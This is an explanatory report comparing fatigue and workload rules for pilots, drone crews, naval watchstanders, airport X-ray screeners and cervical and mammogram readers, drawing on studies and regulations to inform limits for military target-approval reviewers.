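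In February 2026, Garamendi and three other members of the House introduced the *Safe Skies Act of 2026*, which would end the exclusion. In July, CAPA (2026), a coalition of pilots' unions, was still urging Congress to advance the bill.

The critics are right about fatigue, and the FAA never really disputed that, only how much weight to give the harm. That weighting matters for target approval because a mistaken approval kills people outside the organisation that would pay for extra reviewers. An armed force that counted only its own losses could use the same reasoning to conclude that rest for its reviewers was not worth the expense.

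### Crew rest in the US Air Force

Part 117 makes one exception for war zones. Airlines that fly troops or supplies under a government contract sometimes land where there is no relief crew or safe hotel. The captain may then exceed the daily limit, but not the weekly or monthly limits, to reach the nearest place where the crew can rest or hand over. Afterwards the crew must rest for as long as it was on duty, up to 24 hours, and the airline must report what happened.

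The armed forces write their own rules for their crews. The US Air Force's are in its manual *Flight Operations* (2022). Crew members normally get 12 hours off before a flight duty period, with the chance of eight hours' uninterrupted sleep. The duty limit varies with the aircraft and crew. It is generally 12 hours for the pilot of a single-seat fighter and 16 for the basic crew of a transport, or 24 if the transport has extra pilots and somewhere to sleep. The Air Force gives its crews slightly more rest than Part 117 does, but allows some of them a working day that the FAA called "almost always unsafe" for passenger flights.

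Commanders can waive these limits. As Air Force chief of staff, General David Goldfein announced that he would delegate the decision to wing commanders, the officers in charge of the flying units at a base. He wanted to settle who could approve an exception when a combat mission required one, and said crew rest itself was not the problem.

There is a sound argument for letting the commander on the spot waive crew rest. The commander knows how urgent the mission is and how the crew has slept, and a request to a distant headquarters could arrive too late to help troops under fire. But the waiver depends on military need, and the officer who judges that need is also responsible for getting the mission flown. Airlines face a similar conflict of interest, which is why Part 117 caps most extensions and makes the airline report the long ones. Without a similar cap, commanders may waive a 12-hour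 rest requirement in the hardest months, when crews have slept least.

### Drone crews on rotating shifts

The Air Force treats its drone crews as aircrew, so crew rest rules apply to them even when they work from a ground station in Nevada. Their job resembles target review more than an airline pilot's does, because a pilot and a sensor operator watch video for hours, looking for something that may not appear. The aircraft can fly for longer than a crew can work, and one crew can hand it over to the next in flight, so squadrons work in shifts around the clock.

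A rest requirement does little to prevent fatigue from shift changes. Suppose a pilot finishes a week of day shifts at 4 p.m. on Friday and starts a week of nights at 11 p.m. on Sunday. The pilot has had 55 hours off, more than four times the minimum. But sleep specialists told the committee that advised the FAA on Part 117 that the body clock adjusts by only about an hour a day, so this pilot would spend most of the week watching a screen with a body clock still set for sleep.

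In the 2000s, Air Force researchers led by Anthony Tvaryanas surveyed crews of the Predator, an armed drone, before and after their squadron changed its shift pattern to reduce fatigue. Reported fatigue did not fall significantly. About 40% of the crew members said they had a moderate or high chance of falling asleep while operating the aircraft. In a larger Air Force survey, made public in 2011, nearly half of the pilots of the Predator and its successor, the Reaper, reported high stress. Crews named long hours and frequent shift changes among the main causes.

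These surveys suggest that a squadron can comply with crew rest rules and still have people nodding off at the controls. However, they rely on self-reports, and the first covered a single squadron with no comparison group, so something else may have changed between the two surveys. Stress is also not the same as sleepiness. The surveys did not test whether tired crews misidentified more people or vehicles, which is what a target approval cell would most need to know.

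Duty hours also do not measure how much a crew had to decide. A crew may watch an empty compound for ten hours on one shift, then follow three vehicles, lose one and fire at the other two on another. Each shift counts as one flight duty period. A target approval cell that copied the 12-hour limit would still have no cap on the number of nominations a reviewer could approve in a shift.

### Watches and sleep in the US Navy

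In the summer of 2017, two US Navy destroyers, the *Fitzgerald* and the *John S. McCain*, collided with merchant ships in separate accidents that killed seventeen sailors. The NTSB found that the Navy's ineffective oversight, including its failure to limit fatigue, contributed to the *Fitzgerald* collision.

Many ships had been using a watch schedule that made regular sleep impossible. Under the "five and dime", a sailor stood watch for five hours and then had ten hours off. Because the cycle lasted 15 hours, a sailor whose first watch began at midnight would start the next ones at 3 p.m., 6 a.m., 9 p.m. and noon. Ten hours off is as much rest as an airline pilot gets, but it fell at a different time each day, and sailors also had to fit drills, maintenance and meals into it.

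In late 2017, the Navy's surface forces ordered ships to adopt schedules that repeat every 24 hours. With three hours on and nine off, for example, a sailor stands the same two watches every day and can go to bed at the same time. The policy also called for giving sailors the chance to sleep seven hours a day, either in one stretch or as five hours plus a two-hour nap. Most duty rules protect time off without setting any of it aside for sleep, as this policy did.

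Compliance was poor. In May 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that ships were applying the policy inconsistently. From a survey of officers, it estimated that only 14% were getting enough sleep and 67% slept five hours or less a day. The officers were reporting from memory and some may have underestimated their sleep, but an error of half an hour or so would not bring many of them up to seven hours.

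The auditors also found that the Navy was assigning its ships about 15% fewer enlisted sailors than they needed, and a new watch schedule can't make up for missing people. If three sailors are qualified for a position that must be staffed at all times, each stands eight hours of watch a day. If one is missing, the other two each stand 12 hours and have to fit maintenance, drills, meals and sleep into the other 12.

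## Airport X-ray screeners: the 20-minute rule

Airport screeners in the European Union normally look at X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, tested that limit on professional screeners, first in an experiment and then for four months at an airport. She and her colleagues found little sign that detection gets worse after 20 minutes, except when the images come quickly.

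### What the rule requires

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* normally limits screeners to 20 minutes of reviewing images, followed by at least 10 minutes without them. This limit applies only when there is "an uninterrupted flow of images to be reviewed", so a screener at a small airport with long gaps between flights can sit at the monitor for much longer. The wording does not specify how long a gap must be to count as an interruption.

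Screeners usually spend the 10 minutes away from the monitor on another job at the checkpoint, such as searching bags by hand or telling passengers how to prepare their luggage. By the staffing formula for controllers' breaks, 20 minutes on and 10 off takes three people for every two monitors, but the third person is doing work that the checkpoint needs anyway. Remote screening, which moves the monitors to a separate, quieter room, makes rotation less efficient because screeners lose time walking to and from the checkpoint. This is the main reason airports have asked for longer sessions.

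The European limit was still in force in 2023, according to Buser. Britain kept *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* when it left the European Union and has since cut parts of it. *The Aviation Security (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) removed the chapter on cargo, and the *Aviation Security (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2024* (2024) removed the one on hold baggage. In July 2026 the British version still had its chapter on passengers and cabin baggage, where the 20-minute rule appeared in the original.

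It is unclear why the limit is 20 minutes rather than 15 or 40. Buser traces it to vigilance research, which began with wartime radar operators, but her only source for this is an airport security expert her team consulted in 2019. The limit dates from the 1990s or earlier, before anyone had published a study of how professional screeners' detection changes during a session.

### A few seconds for each bag

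A screener decides whether each bag can go through or needs a search by hand. At the airport where Buser and her colleagues ran their field study, screeners took less than four seconds on average to decide, and sent about one bag in nine to be searched. They saw an average of 8.7 images a minute, according to *Science & Security Issue 29*, a newsletter from CASRA, an organisation chaired by one of the researchers, Adrian Schwaninger. At that pace, a screener sees about 174 bags in 20 minutes.

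Screeners rarely see bombs or guns, though they often see forbidden liquids. The list of prohibited items is long, and other objects in the bag can hide them. But each image stays in view for several seconds, unlike a skip on Mackworth's clock, and the screener must decide on every bag, so a moment's inattention doesn't necessarily cause a miss.

How much this helps depends on the queue, because screeners have to work faster on busy days. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, tested the effect of time pressure by giving 45 novices either five or ten seconds for each X-ray image. The novices viewed each image through a small window that they moved with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of each bag they had examined. Those with five seconds were worse at detecting threats and looked at less of the harmless bags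 before clearing them.

Rieger and colleagues also gave the novices a software aid for half of the test. It marked each bag as safe or dangerous and was right 85% of the time. Overall, the novices did worse with the aid than without it. Professionals might have handled the aid's mistakes better, but the result is a reason not to assume that software advice will make up for a shortage of time.

### Fictional threats in real bags

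People miss more targets when targets are rare, and a screener may work for years without seeing a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts a pre-recorded image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray images of roughly 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. The screener decides as usual and then learns whether the image contained a fictional threat. Without this feedback, a screener who let a knife through would usually never find out.

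The software also records each screener's hit rate, the share of fictional threats they find. At many European airports, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to the monitor. A target approval cell could measure its reviewers similarly by planting test cases in its lists.

Measuring a screener's hit rate reliably takes a lot of data. Buser analysed 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years. To check how consistent the hit rate was, she split each screener's results into two sets and compared them. It took about 100 fictional threats per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, where 1 means no measurement error. She considers that adequate for a rough comparison but wants at least 0.8 before an airport sends anyone for compulsory retraining. Reliability *R* followed a standard formula in which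 *R*/(1 − *R*) rises in proportion to the number of cases, so reaching 0.8 would take about 170.

A screener in the long-session group of the field study saw only about five fictional threats per session, so it would take about 19 sessions to collect 100. The hit rate can therefore help a supervisor identify a weak screener over several months, but it cannot show whether someone is too tired to continue on a given afternoon. By the end of the four years, it took 205 fictional threats to reach the reliability that 92 had given at the start, probably because screeners had come to know the images and most screeners now scored highly.

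Buser compared screeners' hit rates on fictional threats with their results in 1,194 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher hit rates also did better in the covert tests. On average, screeners found 79.5% of the real items, a lower share than for the fictional ones, so the software makes them look somewhat better than they are.

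One reason may be that some of the images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe or a gun lying on top of a small purse. They judged this of 8% of the images where the software had put the threat in a bag and 65% of those where it had put the threat among loose items in a tray. These ratings may overstate how much screeners notice at work, since the researchers had spent an hour teaching them what to look for. The same screeners said that only 14% of the images looked artificial in general.

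Screeners may learn to spot flaws in the test images instead of the weapons. This also affects research that uses the hit rate to measure attention, because a tired screener may still notice a gun that appears to float above a purse while missing one packed under a laptop. Easy images could therefore hide part of a real decline in attention.

### An hour with and without breaks

In an experiment published in 2020, Buser and her colleagues recruited 71 screeners from a European airport to examine X-ray images for 60 minutes on each of two days, three to five weeks apart. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes, as the European rule requires, and the other worked without breaks. Half the bags contained a gun, knife or bomb on one day, and one in eight did on the other.

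Both groups got slightly better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones after the first 20 minutes and then stayed level. The breaks made no measurable difference to detection, but the screeners who worked without them reported more distress afterwards.

Screeners did change how readily they flagged a bag. When threats were rare, they raised fewer false alarms after the first 20 minutes. When half the bags contained a threat, they raised more. They had been told how common threats would be, but apparently had to experience it before they adjusted. An earlier four-hour laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues found a pattern similar to the one with rare threats. In the fourth hour, screeners worked faster, found fewer threats and raised fewer false alarms than in the first, but their measured sensitivity did not fall significantly.

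To separate sensitivity from criterion, the team had to replace d′. It suggested that screeners were better at telling bags apart when threats were rarer, even though they also spent less time on each bag, which the researchers thought implausible. The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence varies as much among harmless bags as among dangerous ones. In X-ray images it seems to vary more among the dangerous ones, perhaps because some threats are obvious and others are very hard to recognise. The team used a more general formula:

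*d*ₐ = √(2/(1 + *s*²)) × [z(H) − *s* z(F)]

H, F and z mean the same as in the formula for d′. The new term, *s*, is the spread of the evidence among harmless bags divided by its spread among dangerous ones. If the two spreads are equal, *s* is 1 and the formula gives d′. The team estimated *s* at 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.89.

This can change the explanation for a tiring reviewer's results. The reviewer who first flagged 8 of 10 bad nominations and 18 of 90 good ones later flagged 6 of the bad ones and 7 of the good ones. *d*′ was almost the same both times, which suggested only a stricter criterion. But if *s* is 0.65, *d*ₐ falls from 1.65 early in the shift to 1.39 later, so the reviewer has also become worse at telling the cases apart. A target approval cell would need to estimate *s* for its own cases before it could tell whether a reviewer had only become stricter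 or had also become less accurate at distinguishing bad nominations from good ones.

The experiment is good evidence against a steep decline within an hour, but not against a small one. The researchers acknowledge that they had too little data to confirm a two-percentage-point fall in the hit rate. Even the rarer threats appeared in one bag in eight, far more often than at an airport, and missing one had no consequences. Two sessions several weeks apart can't show what happens to people who work this way several times a day.

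### Up to an hour at a working airport

The best evidence for a limit near 20 minutes is Meuter and Lacherez's analysis of four months of threat image projection data from an Australian airport, where sessions lasted up to 30 minutes. The hit rate fell as a session went on when screeners saw more than 5.4 images a minute, but held steady when they saw fewer. Buser's 2020 paper describes the fall as a small drop of about two percentage points, while her 2023 paper reports a fall from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. If the second account is right, screeners were missing about twice as many threats after half an hour as at the start. The airport's system did not record false alarms, so we cannot tell whether screeners had become less able to see the threats or less willing to flag them.

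Buser and her colleagues then ran a longer trial at an international airport with remote screening. They randomly divided the screeners at one checkpoint into two groups. One group could work for up to 60 minutes but could stop earlier if tired or unable to concentrate, while the other kept to about 20 minutes. The national aviation authorities allowed the trial on condition that the researchers monitored detection and stopped if security was at risk. The trial lasted 18 weeks, and 41 screeners completed enough sessions for the analysis.

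| | Up to 60 minutes, free to stop | About 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 22 | 19 |
| Average session | 34.7 minutes | 20.8 minutes |
| Fictional threats found | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Bags sent for a hand search | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Average time per image | 3.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

The two groups performed almost identically. But the groups were small and hit rates varied widely between screeners, so a real difference of three or four percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

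The researchers learned more from how performance changed within the long sessions, which included over 6,000 fictional threats. At the average pace of 8.7 images a minute, the hit rate fell too little to rule out chance, but at 12 a minute the decline was clear. The study's published coefficients imply that at the faster pace a typical screener would find about 87% of fictional threats fairly early in a session and about 81% fairly late (one standard deviation either side of the average time on task).

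Buser and her colleagues consider the overall effect small because only 15% of the images came at such a fast pace. That is reasonable if threats arrive at random, but a smuggler can choose the busiest hour.

Screeners also worked faster and sent fewer bags to be searched as the session went on. The team favours a theory, proposed by Rubinstein in 2020, that people save effort on long inspection tasks by speeding up and flagging less. It fits the results better than the idea that boredom makes attention lapse, since a bored screener should do worst when there are few images. But the airport recorded only how many bags screeners rejected and did not check which of them were harmless, so the team could not tell whether sensitivity had fallen too.

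Both airport studies suggest that pace matters at least as much as time spent screening. The European rule partly accounts for pace by exempting screeners whose images arrive with gaps, but it treats every uninterrupted flow alike. In 20 minutes, a screener might see 174 bags at the average pace or 240 at the faster one. The studies differ on what pace is too fast. The Australian figure for a heavy load was well below the average load in the European trial, so an airport or a target approval cell would have to find its own threshold.

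### The freedom to stop

Based on the trial, Buser suggests that airports consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. Ideally, screeners would decide how long to continue after the first 20 minutes, up to a fixed maximum. Her main reasons are the average session of about 35 minutes and a survey that 15 of the screeners completed. On average, they said the work became difficult after 39 minutes and the best length was 32, but their answers varied widely.

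The average session length of 35 minutes is a poor guide to when screeners' attention runs out, because it partly reflects how the airport ran its checkpoint. Screeners gave a reason for finishing early in 436 of their 1,170 long sessions. They stopped for reasons of their own in only 129 of those, and outside circumstances ended the rest.

The freedom to stop may also make the results for long sessions look better than they otherwise would. If screeners leave when they feel their concentration slipping, those still reviewing images after 50 minutes are mostly people who still feel alert. The results can't show how well screeners would do if a supervisor required them to work for 50 minutes. CASRA attaches the same condition to its own advice, and recommends that any airport extending its sessions monitor detection carefully.

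Nobody has compared long sessions that screeners can end when they choose with equally long ones that they can't. The closest test is a laboratory study by Chavaillaz and colleagues, in which students inspected bags for an hour. Some took breaks whenever they liked, and others took five- or ten-minute breaks after every 20 minutes. Detection was the same in all the groups. In the airport trial, the group with longer sessions reported feeling more engaged, which may have been because they had more control over their work or because they knew they were part of a study.

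The stronger argument for letting screeners choose when to stop is that they differ so much. In the trial, differences between individual screeners explained over five times as much of the variation in hit rates as time on task, pace, time of day and date combined. A 20-minute limit will be too short for some people and perhaps too long for others at a busy checkpoint. But people don't always judge their own fatigue well, and a screener facing a long queue may feel unable to leave, so a maximum is still worth having. The right to stop also helps little unless someone is free to take over the monitor.

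## Cervical slide readers: the 100-slide daily cap

In the United States, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) require laboratories to limit how many cervical slides each person reads in a day. Laboratories can do this because most smears can wait until the next day, whereas airport screeners have to keep up with the queue.

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells on a glass slide. A laboratory specialist called a cytotechnologist moves the slide under a microscope in small steps, looking for cells that are cancerous or could become so. One specimen usually holds between 30,000 and 200,000 cells, according to the pathologists' society ASCP, and only a few may be abnormal. If the cytotechnologist flags the slide as abnormal, a supervisor must check it. If the cytotechnologist calls it normal, usually nobody looks at it again, so a missed abnormality may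 go unnoticed until the woman's next test or until she falls ill.

### Why the cap covers every employer

In November 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* published an article whose title attributed much undetected cervical cancer to laboratory errors (cited in Birdsong, 2012). IRE, an association of investigative reporters, says the newspaper found "laboratory sweatshops" in which about one in four cancers went undetected. Paxton (2010) reports in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* that some laboratories paid readers by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day, and credits the newspaper with opening the way to CLIA.

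California already had a cap, but it wasn't working. State law barred laboratories from asking a reader to examine more than 75 slides a day, but readers could volunteer for more. The Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears* (May 1988) reported that many did, because laboratories paid them by the slide. Readers could also take a second job, and the president of the state's cytotechnologists' association estimated that about 150 people in the Los Angeles area were working two jobs and averaging 150 to 250 slides a day.

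The laboratories' trade association opposed a stricter state limit, arguing that it was arbitrary because readers differ in ability. Virginia Cardin, who ran a large laboratory in North Hollywood, thought 80 to 100 slides a day was reasonable but worried that laboratories would have no reason to hire slower readers if they could find people who reliably read the full 80.

The federal rule closed both of California's loopholes by applying the limit of 100 slides in 24 hours to each person, across all laboratories and whether or not the work is voluntary. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard; Cytotechnologist responsibilities* (1992) requires readers to log the slides they examine for every employer and the hours they spend on them.

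Gutierrez (2016), in *Cytology Workload Issues*, a presentation for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), described the 100-slide cap as expert consensus. No experiment established the number. Ann Moriarty, who chaired the cytopathology committee of the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that the original numbers came "without any scientific backing".

### The daily maximum and the personal limit

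A reader may examine the full 100 slides only over a workday of at least eight hours. For anyone who spends less time reading, the limit shrinks in proportion:

maximum slides = 100 × hours spent reading / 8

The formula allows 12.5 slides an hour, or 50 in four hours of reading and 87 in seven, so it limits average speed as well as the daily total. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspects laboratories for the College, told Paxton that even a laboratory that handled one slide a year could break the rule by reading it in four minutes.

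The 100 slides are only the outer limit. The laboratory's technical supervisor, normally a pathologist, must also set a personal maximum for each reader and reassess it at least every six months. The rule, in the eCFR, bases this limit on two checks of the reader's work:

- Someone qualified re-reads at least 10% of the cases that the reader called negative, before the laboratory reports the results. The sample must include randomly chosen cases and women at higher risk of cervical cancer.
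- The supervisor compares the reader's interpretation of abnormal slides with his or her own.

Laboratories must also compare each reader's results with the laboratory's overall figures. When a woman is found to have cancer or a high-grade precancerous change, the laboratory re-reads her negative slides from the previous five years, if it still has them. This can reveal missed abnormalities on slides outside the 10% sample.

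Re-reading can undercount a laboratory's errors, because the second reader can miss the same cells. Suppose two laboratories each receive 100 abnormal slides and re-read everything their readers call negative. In the first, the readers find 90, and the re-readers catch half of the ten misses. In the second, the readers find 80, and the re-readers catch a quarter of the 20 misses. Both laboratories record five errors, but the first leaves five abnormal slides undetected and the second leaves 15. These pairs of detection rates come from Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, a submission to the committee that advises the government on CLIA. Gill, an independent consultant, also cites a laboratory that re-read 200,000 tests in three months and found no errors by 33 of its 65 readers. He suspects poor re-reading in such cases, and thinks laboratories have little incentive to re-read well.

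Personal limits have made little difference in practice. Bredt estimated in 2010 that laboratories set the limit at the maximum for 95% to 99% of readers. If so, supervisors rarely used the one part of the rule that adjusts the cap to a reader's accuracy.

Laboratories also struggled to notice when a reader exceeded a limit. Bredt had never inspected one that had caught a breach itself. The record forms made it easy to see whether a reader had passed 100 slides, but somebody had to use a calculator to check the total against the hours. Inspectors who find a breach require the laboratory to re-read every slide that the person examined that day. Regulators can also close laboratories. According to the CDC, the federal public health agency, they closed ten cytology laboratories as a threat to public health between 1992 and 1994, less than 1% of the total. The figure covers closures for any reason,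 so it does not show how many of the ten had overworked their readers.

### Machines that choose where to look

In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans each slide and picks out 22 small areas, called fields of view, for the reader to examine. The FocalPoint system followed in 2008 and picks out ten, according to Gagnon (2012), in *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload*. If every field looks normal, the reader can report the slide as negative without examining the rest. If any looks abnormal, the reader has to examine the whole slide.

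This saves time on most slides, so the FDA let readers examine more each day, up to 200 with ThinPrep and 170 with FocalPoint. *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices* (Faison, 2012) explains how the agency set these limits. In each manufacturer's trial, researchers recorded how many slides each reader examined and for how many hours. They excluded days of less than four hours and data from readers whose accuracy had fallen. They then took an hourly rate at the 85th to 90th percentile and multiplied it by eight, with no allowance for breaks.

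Leaving out the inaccurate readers makes sense if the aim is to find the highest safe speed. But the result describes fast readers who stayed accurate, and it assumes they could keep that pace all day. Elsheikh (2015), a pathologist who helped write professional guidance on workload, objected that no reader in the trials had read that many slides in a day.

The limits also depended on how often readers had to examine a whole slide. They did so for 22% of slides in the ThinPrep trial and 31% in the FocalPoint trial. A laboratory with more abnormal slides would need more time for the same number of slides, but the labels gave no method for adjusting the limits. Some laboratories counted a slide once even if the reader had examined it both ways, while government inspectors counted differently.

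In July 2010 the FDA settled the matter with a weighted count, which the reader must keep to 100 or less:

| How the reader examines the slide | Counts as | Minutes implied by the count | Minutes estimated from the ThinPrep trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected fields only | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.35 |
| Whole slide only | 1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Selected fields, then whole slide | 1.5 | 7.2 | 6.15 |

The trial estimates start from the old cap of 100 slides in eight hours, an average of 4.8 minutes for each full reading. If 200 machine-assisted slides also fill eight hours and 22% of them need a full reading, viewing the fields must take about 1.35 minutes a slide. That gives a weight of about 0.28 for a slide where only the fields are viewed and 1.28 for one that also gets a full reading. The same times fit the FocalPoint trial, which had a limit of 170 slides. The FDA rounded the weights up to 0.5 and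 1.5, which Faison called simpler and safer.

Suppose a reader examines 100 machine-assisted slides in a day, 70 by their fields only and 30 both by their fields and in full. The 70 count as 35 and the 30 count as 45, for a total of 80. The reader can still add 20 to that count, for example by examining 40 more slides by their fields only. With the unrounded weights, the first 100 slides would have counted as 58, so the rounding provides a considerable safety margin. A target approval cell could likewise weight each nomination by how much of the file the reviewer has to read.

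The weighted count gives extra weight to a full reading, which is fair because it takes longer, but a reader under pressure to finish more slides can do so by finding fewer of them suspicious. Each decision to examine a whole slide uses up the allowance for two more slides examined by their fields only. If a reader examines a proportion *p* of slides both ways, the daily maximum is 100/(0.5 + *p*) slides. That is 138 slides at 22%, and 188 at 3%, a rate that Elsheikh says some laboratories have reported.

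### Workload and missed abnormalities

Elsheikh describes two studies, one using ThinPrep and the other FocalPoint, in which researchers asked three cytotechnologists to increase their pace in stages over six to eight weeks. Once readers passed 100 slides a day, they spent less time on each field and examined fewer slides in full. They also found fewer abnormalities and missed a larger share of them. All these changes were statistically significant.

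In Elsheikh's own study, the readers also seemed to want more evidence before flagging a slide. They less often used the borderline category, which is for cells that look odd but may be harmless. A larger share of the slides they put in it came from women who tested positive for human papillomavirus, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. The airport screeners similarly sent fewer bags for a hand search as their sessions went on.

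A review by Renshaw and Elsheikh compared earlier studies of ThinPrep, counting every slide as one regardless of how the reader examined it. Below 60 slides a day, workload made no difference to accuracy. Between 60 and 103, readers consistently found more high-grade changes with the machine than without it. Above 103, the machine gave no advantage, apparently because the higher workload cancelled out its benefit.

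In most of the missed cases, the machine had put abnormal cells in at least one of the fields, and the reader had passed over them. Software that directs readers to the right place doesn't help much if they have too little time to look properly.

The two experiments had only six participants between them, and the readers knew they were supposed to speed up. Most of the other evidence comes from comparing laboratories that may differ in other ways. FDA officials told the advisory committee in February 2012 that their own studies of manual and machine-assisted workloads had shown no difference in accuracy. But according to the minutes, which the CDC published, Gutierrez also said the agency had found significantly worse performance in the afternoon than in the first four hours of the morning. The minutes give no figures, but if the finding is right, the daily total matters less than when the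 reader stops or rests.

A newer system gives stronger reason to doubt that speed itself causes errors. Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), the manufacturer's instructions, describes software that photographs the whole slide and shows the reader a gallery of suspicious cells. In a trial of 1,994 slides, readers found 81.5% of high-grade changes and cancers with the software and 74.0% with an ordinary microscope, though they also raised somewhat more false alarms with the software. The 12 readers' median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds a case, but slower readers did not generally find a larger share of the abnormal slides. The fastest reader found 92.3% of them and correctly cleared 93.8% of the normal ones, while the slowest found 98.0% but cleared only 72.6%.

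But that comparison is between different people, and a skilled reader may be both quick and accurate and still get worse when told to go faster. The readers were also not working on the trial full-time, and between 31% and 39% of the slides at each site were abnormal, compared with 7.3% in the ThinPrep trial. The results therefore can't show what happens late in a day of 200 mostly normal cases. The label nevertheless allows up to 200 cases a day, because it counts each case as half a slide, or one and a half if the reader also examines the glass slide in full.

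### Seventy slides, or eighty, or a hundred

In 2011 the American Society of Cytopathology advised laboratories that use the imaging systems to keep their readers' average to 70 slides a day under the FDA's count. That equals 100 actual slides if readers examine 80 by their fields only and 20 both by their fields and in full. With the same mix, the federal maximum would allow 142. Renshaw and Elsheikh found that the machine's advantage disappeared at close to the lower figure.

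The society also recommended at most seven hours of reading a day, with two 15-minute breaks, half an hour for lunch, and no other work during the breaks. To discourage readers from skipping full readings, it advised laboratories to examine in full at least 15% of machine-assisted slides, or twice the share found to be abnormal, whichever is greater. The cytotechnologists' own society, ASCT, supported the seven-hour limit in *Workload Recommendation On Automated Pap Test Screening* (2012) and thought 70 slides might be more appropriate than 100. It also wanted a larger study covering different kinds of laboratory.

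The advisory committee recommended standard criteria for setting each reader's personal limit, but did not endorse a number. It agreed that a lower limit might improve quality, but warned that women could wait longer for results, pay more or find it harder to get a test.

States can set stricter limits than the federal government. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) gives the state's current limit as 80 cervical slides a day, or 100 slides in total if the rest come from other parts of the body. A laboratory director can raise the cervical limit to 96 for an experienced reader with a record of accuracy who reads only cervical slides. In August 2026 the department proposed raising the limit to 100 for everyone and deleting the exception for experienced readers.

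The proposal keeps the personal limits but would require eight hours of actual reading for the full 100 slides, whereas the current text refers to an eight-hour workday. The state's guidance already excludes breaks and other duties when adjusting the limit for shorter hours. A reader who spends seven hours at the microscope may now examine 70 cervical slides and could examine 87 under the proposal. The document gives no evidence that readers can handle the increase safely, and the experiments with machine-assisted slides are a reason for caution.

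### When the maximum becomes the target

Federal law forbids laboratories to use the maximum as a performance target. But Elsheikh reports that some laboratories encourage readers to meet "productivity expectations", which are usually legal because the laboratory sets them for each reader and requires no minimum number of slides. Cardin's worry about slower readers was reasonable, because at the 2012 meeting a professor who trained cytotechnologists described one who faced dismissal for not keeping up with the laboratory's top rate.

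Nobody knows how common this is. The surveys that Elsheikh presented to the committee covered smaller laboratories and left out the large commercial ones, which read most of the country's Pap tests. One committee member pointed out that there was no evidence of laboratories exceeding the legal maximum, only concern that some used it as a target. Bredt had heard some laboratory directors defend high targets, arguing that certain readers do better at a fast pace because they get into a rhythm.

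A cap can still do some good when laboratories treat it as a quota, because both readers and the women whose slides they read are better off if the employer expects 100 slides a day rather than 200. Moriarty considered workload limits a key reason quality had improved since 1988. But laboratories also began compulsory re-reading under the same law, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the cap.

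The other common criticism, that a daily cap does nothing about speed, is only partly true of the American rule, which also limits average speed. A reader who finishes 100 slides in five hours has broken it. But enforcement depends on honest records of hours, and a reader can still rush some slides as long as the average stays within the limit. The rule also doesn't require breaks. Gill, who wanted lower limits, warned that "adjusting numbers alone is insufficient" if laboratories ignored the effect of long uninterrupted reading on attention.

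Gutierrez presented a CDC study that timed 102 cytotechnologists at work. The median time for a whole slide was close to the 4.8 minutes that the federal cap implies. A limit based on the slower 75th-percentile time might have to be lower than 100 slides a day. The match with the median is only weak support for the cap, because the readers were already working under it and may have adjusted their pace.

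Gutierrez proposed replacing the fixed weights with personal ones. The imaging system would time each reader and update their weights based on the previous two to four weeks of work, possibly within a fixed range. This would suit naturally quick or slow readers, but a reader who started rushing would get lower weights, and so be allowed to read more slides, unless the laboratory also checked how many abnormalities that reader was missing.

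## Mammogram readers: batch length and case order

Readers in England's breast screening programme work at their own pace and choose when to take breaks. The programme requires them to examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms (breast X-rays) a year. Between 2012 and 2014, more than half of England's screening centres took part in a trial of changing the order in which readers saw cases, a low-cost alternative to limits on reading time.

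### Two readers for every woman

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014) describe the normal routine in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*. A batch contains the mammograms of 30 to 50 women, and a reader usually examines it without a break, at about two women a minute. A reader may do one or several batches in a session. The reader decides whether to recall each woman for further tests.

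A second reader then goes through the same batch. If the two disagree about a woman, a third reader or a group arbitrates. At the time, the programme recalled about 40 of every 1,000 women screened and found cancer in about eight of them.

The second opinion is not always independent, because in many centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used the trial's records to compare these readings with the 34% in which the software hid the first decision. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if the decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. When the first reader had cleared her, seeing the decision made almost no difference.

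Second readers therefore seem to have been reluctant to overrule a colleague's suspicion, but no less willing to raise their own. The comparison is imperfect because it is largely between different centres. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader could not see their decisions, even though first readers had no earlier decision to influence them.

### What case order can change

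If readers get worse as they work through a batch, changing the case order would not make them less tired. It would change which cancers a reader working alone misses, but not how many on average. English readers normally follow the order of the women's appointments, so the last woman of the day comes last for both readers. A random order would keep the women with the latest appointments from always being read last.

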